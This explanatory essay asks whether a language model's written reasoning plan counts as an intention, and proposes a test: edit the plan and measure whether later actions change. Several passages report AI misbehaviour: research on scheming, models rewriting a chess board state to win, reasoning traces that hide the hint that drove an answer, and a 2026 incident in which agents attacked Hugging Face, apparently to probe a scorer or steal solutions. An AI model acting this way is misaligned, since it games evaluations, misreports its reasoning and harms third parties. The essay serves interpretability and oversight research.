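# Does a written plan control what a model does? Counterfactual control as a test of intention

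## Intentions and written plans

Counterfactual control is a proposed test of whether a language model's written plan counts as an intention. A plan counts only if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes what the model goes on to do. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or act, and the reasoning often contains sentences like "I will check the test file first" or "better not to mention this to the user". Researchers sometimes read such sentences as signs of what the model intends, as they would if a person had written them. The test draws on decades of debate in the philosophy of action over what an intention is, and on experiments in which researchers edit a model's reasoning and observe what the model does next.

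### Three uses of one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action, and it treats finding what unites them as the main task of the field. A traveler who decides on Wednesday to fly home on Sunday has an intention for the future, even if she has done nothing about it yet. When she hails a cab on Sunday, she does so with the intention of catching her flight. She then boards the plane intentionally, unlike a passenger who has wandered through the wrong gate.

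In 1963, Donald Davidson proposed that to act with an intention is to act from a desire and a belief, with no special state of mind required. The visitor hails the cab because she wants to be on the plane and believes the cab will get her there. It is hard to apply this view to Wednesday, when she intends to fly but has taken no step, so there is no action for the desire and the belief to explain. Davidson later accepted that such "pure intending" exists, and most philosophers since have treated intention as a mental state in its own right and tried to explain the other two uses through it. Some disagree, chiefly Elizabeth Anscombe, who doubted that an intention causes the action that carries it out.

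Even for the majority, the three uses do not correspond neatly. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, each with a target to hit. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows it. Both targets are difficult, so he sensibly tries for each, and by skill he hits the first. He surely hit it intentionally. But if he also intended to hit it, then by symmetry he intended to hit the second, and it would be irrational to intend two things that he knows cannot both happen. Since he did nothing irrational, Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither, and intended only something like giving each game a try. Hugh McCann has objected that this posits more intention-like states than are needed. If Bratman is right, anyone who infers intentions from behaviour should be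 careful, because a skilled and plainly goal-directed success can leave open what exactly the agent intended.

### Intentions as plans

Bratman's own theory starts from the Wednesday case. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans and asks why people form them instead of deciding everything at the last minute. He answers that deliberation takes time, which is often short at the moment of action, and that people need to coordinate their actions with those of others and with their own at other times.

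The Sunday flight is Bratman's example, from his later paper *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Once the visitor has decided to fly on Sunday, the question of whether to go is settled, and she has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. She would have no reason to think about that if she had not formed the intention. Her plan is only partial, and it will fail unless she fills in the means in time. The afternoon limousine would do, but she has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so she rules it out before comparing any prices. Existing plans act as what Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility", which removes the options that do not fit with them. A cab and a bus after the meeting both pass the filter, and she chooses between them by weighing speed against cost.

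When she sees on Sunday that it is six o'clock, the time she had set for the cab, she will normally at least try to take one. Intentions control conduct in this sense. In the days before, she will normally not keep reconsidering her plan. Suppose she learns on Saturday of a slightly cheaper flight on Monday morning. If she thought the plan through again, she might reasonably switch. But thinking it through takes time and effort, and a change would disturb other arrangements, such as her husband's plan to meet her at the airport. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have dropped on reflection. But if the airline cancels the Sunday flight and she comes to believe that she cannot get home that day, she has to reconsider. Otherwise, whether she reconsiders is mostly a matter of habit, since nobody can stop each time to deliberate about whether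 to deliberate.

A desire constrains a person much less than an intention does. The visitor can rationally want to be home on Sunday night and also want to stay for a concert on Monday, knowing that she cannot do both, but it would be irrational for her to intend both. She weighs her desires when deciding what to do, and once she has decided, she has an intention.

An intention also differs from a forecast. The visitor's sister, who knows her habits, may confidently predict that she will fly home on Sunday, but this gives the sister no reason to look up cab fares. If the evidence changes, the sister can change her prediction without losing anything. The visitor may also intend to fly without predicting that she will. She knows that she loses track of time with old friends and might decline to bet on catching the plane, but she still plans to catch it. Many philosophers dispute this last point.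 They hold that intending to do something is, at least in part, believing that one will do it, and they can point to how odd it sounds to say "I intend to fly home on Sunday, but I might not".

The visitor might also have an idle thought about the same flight. Looking out of the hotel window, she thinks "I could go home on Sunday", and by lunch she has forgotten it. The thought doesn't lead her to look for a cab or to rule out a limousine.

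An intention and a belief about the future can be expressed in nearly the same words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do A", which has the form of a statement of belief about the future. Someone who says on Wednesday, "I'm going to fly home on Sunday" might be announcing a decision or reporting a forecast, and a listener can't tell which from the sentence alone. On Bratman's account, the difference lies in which problems the state raises for the speaker, which options it rules out, and whether it lasts until Sunday and then leads her to act.

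One objection to the theory is that people do many things intentionally on the spur of the moment, so if intentions are plans, it is unclear why every intentional action should involve one. This objection has some force against a complete theory of intention, but it matters less for a plan written down in advance, which is close to the case the theory was built for. A greater difficulty in applying the theory to machines is that Bratman describes norms as well as regularities. He holds that an agent with inconsistent plans is open to criticism, and it is not obvious what criticising a language model for irrationality would amount to. The regularities are easier to transfer because an observer can look for them. Bratman himself conjectured in the 1992 paper that the right policy on reconsidering plans might differ between reflective human agents and an artificial planner with limited resources.

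### What a reasoning trace is

The visitor now gives her problem to a model, which she has connected to a program that can book flights. She writes that she needs to get home at the weekend and is seeing a friend on Sunday afternoon. The model writes a few lines about the options, then "I will book the Sunday evening flight", then a booking command.

It produces all of this one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If *c* is the prompt and *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the tokens that follow, the probability of the whole passage is a product of single steps:

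p(*x*₁, …, *xₙ* | *c*) = p(*x*₁ | *c*) × p(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × p(*xₙ* | *c*, *x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁)

Each factor is conditioned on all the earlier tokens. The text that the model writes before its answer or action is its reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. A model that acts through other programs in this way is an agent, and its log contains the trace, the commands and whatever the programs send back. The sentence about the Sunday flight is in that sequence, so it is part of the input from which the model computes the booking command.

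In one respect, a model's written plan is a better candidate for an intention than a note in a person's diary. A person's intention stays in her memory whether or not she writes it down. A standard language model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text and the intermediate results it has computed from that text. Anything decided early in a run can affect later steps only through these, and a plan in plain words is an obvious way to carry it forward.

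It may still do nothing. The formula allows each token to depend on every earlier one and does not require that it does, just as a mathematical function can take an argument and return the same value whatever the argument is. The command to book Sunday evening might come out as it does because the model wrote that it would book Sunday evening. Or the visitor's request might be enough to produce it, in which case the plan and the booking agree because both follow from the request, and a model that had written "Monday morning" would have booked Sunday all the same. Mixtures are possible too: the plan might fix the day while the choice of airline depends on something else entirely. And nothing in the procedure makes a model stand by what it has written. It computes every token afresh, so whether a plan resists reconsideration, as the visitor's does, is something to find out by experiment. (In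 very long runs the surrounding software may also delete or summarise old text, and then a deleted plan can act only through what it has already left behind.)

### Reading motives in a log

Much of the interest in these sentences comes from research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users do not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted another chimpanzee's signs and found that trainers had unknowingly cued them. Summerfield and colleagues see some of the same habits in studies of scheming: reliance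 on anecdotes, missing control conditions, and no clear theory of what would count as evidence.

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about language bears most directly on written plans. They argue that papers in the field often describe models in words the findings do not justify, saying, for example, that models "understand that they are scheming" or are willing to take harmful actions intentionally. One of their examples is a study of models playing chess against a strong chess program. Some models rewrote the state of the board to win, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that at least one of them cheated. But the study's definition of a hack also included merely unexpected moves, on the grounds that an agent making one intentionally might be trying to confuse its opponent. A bad move would look the same, so classifying such moves as hacks meant assuming the intention that needed to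 be shown.

Summerfield and colleagues have a similar worry about reasoning traces. It is contested whether a trace reveals what the model "thinks", though researchers often assume it does. In experiments that added a hint about the right answer to a multiple-choice question, models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but Summerfield and colleagues report that only 20–30% of the traces acknowledged the hint. Most of the traces therefore left out something that influenced the answers.

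Summerfield and colleagues grant that it may be reasonable to take a functionalist stance, which attributes a human intentional state to a system whose behaviour suggests one. They also do not claim that scheming is impossible. Their broader argument is that a model has no single identity and can take on any number of roles, like an actor. We learn little about an actor's own beliefs and desires from his willingness to lock up dissidents on stage. This is a good reason for caution about what "the model" wants in general, but a weaker reason to dismiss plans within a single run. A plan written early in a run may well determine what the model does later, and we can test whether it does without deciding whether the plan belongs to the model or to a role it is playing.

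Some of the confusion comes from the word "intentionality", which philosophers also use for the property of being about something. The sentence "the flight leaves on Sunday" has this property whether or not anyone intends to travel. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by Grindrod that a model's words have it too, because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that even if Grindrod is right, it remains open whether the model does any of this intentionally. So a trace can contain a sentence about a future action without showing whether anything intends that action.

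Whether written reasoning controls action matters most clearly when something has gone wrong and investigators need to know why. In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to an effort to learn how an automated scorer worked. It relied on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them read by AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder's earlier *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions. The break-in alone fits either motive. Using the agents' reasoning to choose between them assumes that the reasoning helped produce the actions. A log can't establish that by itself, because it records only one course of events and includes no run in which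 the reasoning was different.

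## Counterfactual control: the test and the argument for it

Researchers can produce the missing run by taking the log up to the point where the model wrote its plan, substituting a different plan, and letting the model continue. Suppose the booking model wrote "I will book the Sunday evening flight", and they change this to "I will book the Monday morning flight". If the model now books the Monday flight, the written plan affected the booking, and if it still books the Sunday flight, the plan had no effect, at least on that occasion.

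People can draw a weaker or a stronger conclusion from such an experiment. The weaker one is that control is necessary, so a stated plan is an intention only if changing it changes the later action to match. On its own, this lets the test rule out a plan as an intention but never confirm one. The stronger conclusion is that control is also sufficient, so any stated plan that controls the later action is an intention. This would be more useful to anyone reading logs to find a model's motives, but it needs an extra premise that is hard to defend.

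### Setting the plan from outside

The experiment involves a situation, a stated plan and an action. The situation is everything the model has received or written before the plan: the visitor's request, any flight times the booking program has sent back, and the reasoning so far. The situation affects the plan, because the model writes its plan in response to the request. It also affects the action directly, because the request is still in the model's input when it makes the booking. Before the experiment, nobody knows whether the plan also affects the action.

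Without that last arrow, plan and action can still agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a similar example, in which atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm. The reading therefore predicts storms well, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

Moving the needle by hand is an intervention. The entry calls a proper intervention "surgical", meaning that if the effect changes, it changes only because of what the experimenter altered. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to write this down. P(action B | do(plan B)) is the probability of action B when someone has set the plan to B from outside. In the diagram, do(plan B) erases the arrow from the situation to the plan and leaves the other arrows in place. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*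 (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. An intervention replaces the mechanism that normally produces a variable with a fixed value and keeps the other mechanisms and the background state unchanged, so anything the variable cannot affect keeps its old value.

"With everything else held fixed" means that the model's weights and all the text before the plan stay the same. Everything after the plan must be free to change. The model may write several more lines of reasoning before it books, and these lines can pass on the effect of the new plan or cancel it.

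The do-operator matters because P(action B | plan B) can be high even when the plan has no effect on the action. In a log of many customers' requests, most runs with a Monday plan are runs in which the customer wanted to fly on Monday, so most will end in Monday bookings whether or not the plan does anything. This problem disappears within a single situation, because a standard language model computes the same probabilities from the same words, whoever supplied them. Researchers still need to intervene, because a model that almost always writes "Sunday" in a given situation produces few Monday runs to study. But then they usually have to write the Monday plan themselves, and their wording may have effects that the model's own wording would not.

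An intervention can go wrong in other ways. The encyclopedia entry describes an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then sets the barometer needle to match, so the needle still correlates with storms. A researcher would make the same mistake by giving each customer's run the plan that best fitted the request. In the entry's other example, patients take a drug that has no effect of its own, but they recover because they have received a treatment. Similarly, an inserted sentence might change a model's action just by interrupting the model, whatever action the sentence names.

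*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a control for this. The researchers took 240 partial reasoning traces from an agent working on a grid and ran each one three times, appending a different sentence each time and then making the agent act at once, for a total of 720 trials. The first sentence said the agent's second-favourite move was correct, the second had a similar form but named no move, and the third endorsed the current favourite. If the interruption itself caused the effect, the sentence that named no move should have had much the same effect as the one that named the second-favourite.

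The main analysis covered the 201 cases in which the inserted move differed from the one the agent eventually made in its original run. The more strongly the agent already favoured its eventual move, the less the inserted sentence affected it (a rank correlation of −0.42, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). The effect also weakened as the trace went on, and controlling for position in the trace reduced the correlation with confidence to −0.18. A measurement of control therefore applies to a particular point in a run, and the same sentence may have much less effect later. The inserted sentences were also claims about which move was correct, not which move the agent would make, so the experiment changed something closer to a belief than a plan.

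### Measuring control

For two plans A and B, in a given situation, counterfactual control is

control = P(action B | do(plan B)) − P(action B | do(plan A))

Plan A describes action A, and plan B describes action B. Control is 1 if the model always does B after plan B and never does B after plan A. It is 0 if changing the plan doesn't affect the probability of B, and negative if the model is less likely to do B after plan B than after plan A.

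This example uses two booking models and invented figures. Plan A is to book the Sunday flight, plan B is to book the Monday flight, and there are no other flights.

| | Books Monday after plan A | Books Monday after plan B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 80% | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | 10% | 15% | 0.05 |

Both models book Sunday in 90% of the runs with the Sunday plan. If they normally write a Sunday plan, someone who reads only their ordinary logs will see both models follow their plans equally often. But when the plan is changed to Monday, Model 1 usually books Monday, while Model 2 still books Sunday 85% of the time.

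A difference as small as Model 2's is also hard to distinguish from zero. With 100 runs under each plan, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, as large as the difference itself. It would take around 350 runs under each plan for a difference of 0.05 to be two standard errors above zero. For Model 1, 100 runs are more than enough.

The formula counts only changes that match the new plan, whereas some other measures count any change. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, replaces a step in an agent's reasoning with one that contradicts it, lets the agent continue, and compares the new answer with the old. The score is 1 − S, where S is the similarity in meaning between the two answers, from 0 to 1. Any change in the answer's meaning raises the score, even if the new answer doesn't match the new step.

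A new plan can change what a model does without guiding it to the planned action. Suppose a Model 3 behaves like the others after the Sunday plan. After the Monday plan, it books Monday in 10% of runs, and in the other 90% it books nothing and asks the visitor which day she prefers. A measure of change alone would be high, because the model behaves differently in most runs. But Monday bookings are no more common than after the Sunday plan, so control is 0.

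Model 3 also shows that control can depend on the direction of the change. If we instead start from the Monday plan and change it to Sunday, Sunday bookings go from 0% to 90%, so control in this direction is 0.90. When only two actions are possible, control is always the same in both directions, as with Model 1, which scores 0.70 either way. If the model can also do something else, such as ask a question or refuse, researchers should measure both directions.

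The philosophical reason for requiring a match is that an intention is an intention to do something in particular. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies describe monkeys that can intend to reach for different targets, and pair each intention with its own action (I₁ with A₁, I₂ with A₂, and so on). If replacing I₁ with I₂ only made a monkey drop its arm, we would hardly say that I₂ had guided the movement.

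List and Menzies also define making a difference in a way that resembles the formula. One property makes a difference to another if, in all relevantly similar situations, the second is present whenever the first is present and absent whenever the first is absent. The second condition matters because a high value of P(action B | do(plan B)) is little evidence of control if the model would have done B anyway, which is why the formula subtracts the probability of B under plan A. Their definition covers only cases without chance, so using probabilities extends it.

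Their definition also helps to separate a plan's content from its wording. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson target. The pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so the target's being red made the difference, rather than its being crimson. Similarly, if a model books Monday however its plan to book Monday is worded, the plan's content made the difference. If it books Monday only after one particular phrase, something about the phrase made the difference, and the case for calling the plan an intention is weaker.

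### The argument from guidance

The argument that control is necessary is short:

1. Intentions guide conduct.
2. Whatever guides conduct makes a difference to it, other things equal.
3. So a stated plan that makes no difference to conduct, other things equal, does not guide it.
4. So such a plan is not an intention.

The idea that intentions guide conduct is close to common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the case of Lilian, who weighs several courses of action, settles on one and forms an intention, which then leads to what she does. Bratman makes this part of his theory by calling intentions "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", where a pro-attitude is any state of favouring something. On his view, an intention can still fail. If the airline cancels the flight, the visitor still had the intention. For the same reason, researchers should only compare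 plans the model can carry out. If there is no Monday flight, the model's failure to book one doesn't show whether the plan controls its behaviour.

Anscombe would object that an intention is part of what makes an action the action it is, not a cause of it. She may be right about people, but the objection is weaker for a written plan. The plan is separate from the booking and comes before it in the log, so we can ask whether the plan affects the booking. An Anscombean could reasonably reply that anything so separate from the action is not a good candidate for an intention.

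Whether a plan that guides an action also makes a difference to it depends on what we compare the plan with. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, describes a broad family of theories on which a cause makes a difference relative to a suitably chosen alternative. Changing "I will book the Sunday evening flight" to "I will book the Sunday evening flight, in a window seat" will probably not change the day of travel, but that does not show that the original plan had no influence over the day. Changing it to "I will empty the visitor's bank account" might produce a refusal. To show that a plan makes no difference, researchers need to try several alternatives that the model could sensibly have adopted. The phrase "other things equal" is also needed, because something else, such as a firm instruction in the prompt, may produce the same action if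 the plan fails to. The hardest counterexamples to necessity are of this kind.

Another worry is that changing an intention from outside separates it from the reasons behind it. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman, 2018) discusses the philosopher John Campbell's claim that the interventionist account of causation needs amending before it applies to psychology, because it requires interventions to be surgical. Suppose somebody could make the visitor intend to fly on Monday while leaving all her reasons for flying on Sunday in place. She might well notice that the intention made no sense and drop it, but we would not infer from this that her intentions never guide her.

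Models can do something similar. Khanzadeh reports that agents often notice the contradiction an edit introduces and go back to the answer they would normally give. So a low score may mean that the model corrects plans that don't fit its earlier reasoning, and its own plans may still guide it. I think this is the most serious practical difficulty for the necessary condition. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence against control when the replacement is one the model could plausibly have written at that point.

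If we grant its premises, the argument shows that making a difference to action is necessary for being an intention, but not that it is sufficient. The redness of the target makes a difference to the pigeon's pecking, but it isn't one of the pigeon's intentions. To show sufficiency, we need the further premise that a statement about what a model will do is an intention if it makes the model's action match it.

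On Bratman's account, an intention controls action, shapes further planning and resists reconsideration. A written plan could determine the booking without doing the last two, so his account conflicts with a functionalist defense of the test that defines an intention only by its control of action.

An intention can also cause the intended action in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. He shakes because he intended to, but he does not shake intentionally.

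A language model might follow an inserted plan as it would follow an order. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), changes in context easily alter a model's apparent beliefs, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. In that case, the model books Monday because the text in front of it calls for a Monday booking, and it might have done the same if the visitor had written the sentence. We can't tell from the size of the effect whether obeying one's own notes in this way counts as intending. Further conditions could exclude these cases, but then control alone would no longer be sufficient for intention.

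### Being an intention and reporting one

A stated plan might only report an intention that exists somewhere else. Suppose the visitor writes to her sister to say that she is flying home on Sunday. If someone changed the letter to say Monday, she would still go to the airport on Sunday, because the letter only reports what she has decided. But if she has forgotten the details and relies on her diary, changing the diary entry to Monday will probably make her turn up on Monday.

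A model's written plan could be like the diary or like the letter. If it is like the diary, the decision reaches the action through the text, so the argument from guidance applies directly, and changing the text should change the action. If it is like the letter, the model has in effect settled on the Sunday flight while processing the request, and the sentence reports the result. Changing the sentence doesn't change the request or what the model has already computed from it, so the model may still book Sunday, in which case control will be low.

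Low control therefore counts against the claim that the text is an intention. But the model may still have an intention, and the text may report it accurately. Model 2, for example, might write "Sunday" because it has settled on Sunday.

High control leaves some uncertainty too, because changing a report can change the thing it reports. If the sister writes back "See you on Monday, then", the visitor may decide that she misremembered and change her plans. Similarly, a model might read the altered sentence and form a new internal state, which then produces the Monday booking. The text would have controlled the action without being the intention. Experiments that change only text cannot easily distinguish this from the diary case.

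We can still study an intention held outside the written plan. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* argues that the beliefs and desires we attribute to a system to make sense of its behaviour can be real causes on an interventionist theory. If that is right, we could in principle apply the same test to the internal state by changing it and leaving the text alone. Reading such a state is an easier first step. List and Menzies describe work by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded from neurons that encode monkeys' intentions to reach. Their program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the recordings carry information about the intention, but a prediction like this one or the barometer's does not by itself show that changing the neural activity would change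 the reach.

The distinction matters most when researchers suspect deception. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a deceiver must give false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. If a model writes a harmless plan but does something harmful whatever the plan says, the plan has low control over its behavior. A low score could mean that the model is hiding an intention that the plan leaves out, or that the plan is just text with no intention behind it.

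### Faithfulness

Researchers who edit reasoning traces more often say they are testing faithfulness. A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Khanzadeh contrasts this with plausibility, or how convincing the trace is to a human reader. Faithfulness concerns the whole explanation, including the reasons given, whereas control concerns only whether one part of the trace, the plan, affects what follows.

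A plan can control the answer even when the trace is unfaithful. Suppose a question comes with a hint that the answer is C, and the model writes "The chemistry favours C, so I will answer C", when it actually chose C because of the hint. If we change the last words to "so I will answer D", the model answers D. The plan therefore controls the answer, although the trace gives a false account of why the model chose C. A trace can also correctly report a decision and the reasons for it without having any further effect, as the letter to the sister shows.

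Khanzadeh tests faithfulness by asking whether a change in the reasoning changes the answer, which makes faithfulness close to counterfactual control. In one case, an edit made the agent start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. Its final answer was nearly identical to the original, and Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was a justification after the fact. I think this conclusion is too quick, because an agent that recognises a false premise and still gives the correct answer may have used its reasoning well. The edit also changed a claim about the world rather than a plan, so the result is weak evidence about control either way.

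### Intending an outcome

AI researchers have no agreed formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, call the attempt to find one "the road to hell". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the more developed attempts. Its definition also relies on interventions, but these change the outcomes an agent might care about rather than the agent's text.

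The basic idea is that an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also guaranteed that outcome. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen.

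Ward and colleagues then adjust the definition for agents with several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. Guaranteeing any one of these outcomes would not make keeping her money as good as giving it, but guaranteeing all three would. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes. It also requires that no smaller set would do, which prevents the newsletter she also receives from counting as intended.

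The full definition uses a causal model that contains the agent's decision, its utility and various chance events. A policy π is a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent observes, and a setting *e* fixes everything that is random. With π, the agent intentionally causes an outcome *O* in setting *e* if there is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, a set of settings for each variable in *Y* (with *e* among the settings for *O*), and an alternative policy π′ such that

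E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

where E is the expected value and the fixing applies only in the chosen settings. No smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality. In words, the agent had a reason to prefer π to π′, and the reason was to bring about those outcomes in those settings.

This requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility, which an outsider usually doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, which replaces the inequality with a requirement that the agent change its policy when someone fixes the outcomes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy under any intervention and keeps its original policy only when it is strictly better than the alternative. They acknowledge that it is unclear how closely a language model fits that description.

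They try it on the language model GPT-4. In one example, they tell the model to make the user say "banana" once, and the user asks what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already includes the word "banana", GPT-4 stops hinting and agrees that a banana is a good choice. When the user suggests an apple instead, it keeps hinting. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

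In a variation, Ward and colleagues tell GPT-4 that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and ask it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 writes that it first needs to get the user to say "monkey", and moves on to "banana" once the user has said it. The researchers change what the user says but not the written plan. A test of control would instead change "monkey" to "parrot" in the plan, keep the user's words the same, and check whether GPT-4 starts hinting at parrots.

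Ward and colleagues' interventions can also affect a model's behavior in unintended ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, besides guaranteeing that the user knew how to make the explosive, may have told GPT-4 what the instructions were for or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

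The two tests apply to different senses of "intention". Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts and set aside intentions for the future, which a written plan is more like. A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. If the visitor tells Model 2 that she already has a ticket for Sunday evening, it may well stop trying to book one. By the behavioural definition, this would be evidence that it had intended her to have a Sunday ticket, even though changing its written plan to Monday makes almost no difference to what it books.

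## Agreement between a plan and later actions

Plan-action agreement is how often a model's actions match its plan when nobody has changed the plan. In the invented example, both booking models follow their Sunday plans in 90% of runs, although changing the plan has a large effect on only one of them. Researchers can measure agreement across thousands of runs using logs they already have.

Agreement also puts a ceiling on control. Suppose that, in a given situation, a model has written plan A. Control in the direction of A is

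control = P(action A | do(plan A)) − P(action A | do(plan B))

The first term is the agreement rate, since it makes no difference who wrote the plan. The second term is subtracted and can't be negative, so control can't be higher than agreement. If a model carries out a plan in 20% of runs, control is at most 0.20. If it does so in 90% of runs, control could be 0.90, zero, or negative, and ordinary logs are rarely enough to tell which.

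### Matching steps to actions

Suppose the booking model writes a four-step plan: search for Sunday evening flights, book one, order a cab, and email the arrival time to the visitor's husband. To measure agreement, someone has to decide which commands in the log match each step. A program can do this with rules about the type of action and its target. For example, a search with Sunday's date would match the first step. A step like "think about which airline is best" has no matching command, so the program has to leave it out.

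Such rules can give wrong results even when the plan covers only one action. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that operate phones by tapping and swiping. Its program finds the last phrase in the reasoning that names an action and compares it with the model's next action. If the model mentions an app's "Home" tab, the program may count this as a plan to press the phone's home button.

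When a plan has several steps, researchers can also check their order. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, count a plan as preserved only if every step that can be matched to an action occurs in the declared order. Extra actions in between are allowed. In one of their household tasks, the plan is to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent looks on two countertops before it finds the mug, but the extra looking doesn't count against it. A step also counts as performed if the action fails, for example if the agent tries to clean the mug but can't.

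Researchers can instead give the plan and the log to another language model and ask whether the actions followed the plan. This judge can recognise a step in unfamiliar wording, but it assesses only what it is asked about. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge in puzzle games where one model sets sub-goals and another chooses the moves. The researchers also asked both models to describe the state of the game. In 82.9% of the runs in which the second model always pursued its assigned sub-goal, the two descriptions conflicted at least once about where things were or what was possible.

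When a model's actions don't match its plan, the model may have misunderstood the game rather than disregarded the plan. Li and colleagues gave one small model accurate facts about the game while keeping the sub-goal and the screen the same. The share of its first moves that brought it closer to the sub-goal rose from 32.2% to 80.9%.

### Long plans

Oota and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks: household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). Each model first wrote a plan, then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in its input. Nothing forced it to follow the plan. The table gives the percentage of runs that followed the order declared in the plan, averaged over three repetitions.

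| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The abstract gives a narrower range of 22–45%, which excludes WebArena and Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The WebArena figures may be unreliable, because the main text gives 65.6–69.1% for the same measure.

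The models preserved longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, they preserved 36.5–49.6% of plans with four or five steps, 4.8–21.4% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones, though there were few of these. Some decline is inevitable because missing a single step fails the whole plan. An agent that completes each step in order with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, will preserve 73% of three-step plans but only 39% of nine-step plans. DeepSeek's decline on Mind2Web was steeper than this, from 73.3% for its shortest plans to 10.0% for plans with eight to ten steps. Harder tasks probably had longer plans, and each run allowed only 24 actions, so some agents may have reached the limit before finishing.

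Judging whether an agent has followed a plan is also hard. Two people independently read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same verdict on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with each reader was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. The table is therefore stronger evidence that models often depart from long plans than it is of the exact rates.

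Oota and colleagues then built software that enforces a plan, for example by splitting the task into sub-goals and giving them to the model one at a time. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 84%. Because the software guarantees the declared order, we learn little about whether the model would have followed the plan unaided.

### Sensible changes of plan

An agent can break its declared order for a good reason. Suppose the booking model searches for Sunday evening flights and finds them all full. It books a Sunday train, orders a cab to the station and emails the new arrival time. On a check like Oota and colleagues', the plan fails at its second step. On Bratman's account, the model acted as a reasonable planner should by reconsidering once it learned that the plan could not succeed. It would have stayed closer to the declared plan if it had kept trying to book a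 full flight.

This affects many of the runs in the table. Before writing a plan, each model chose one of four planning modes, and the instructions for the "sequential" mode allow the agent to revise the remaining steps as it goes. DeepSeek chose this mode for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in every repetition. When it revised a plan in these tasks, it was following the mode it had declared, but the check could still record a break.

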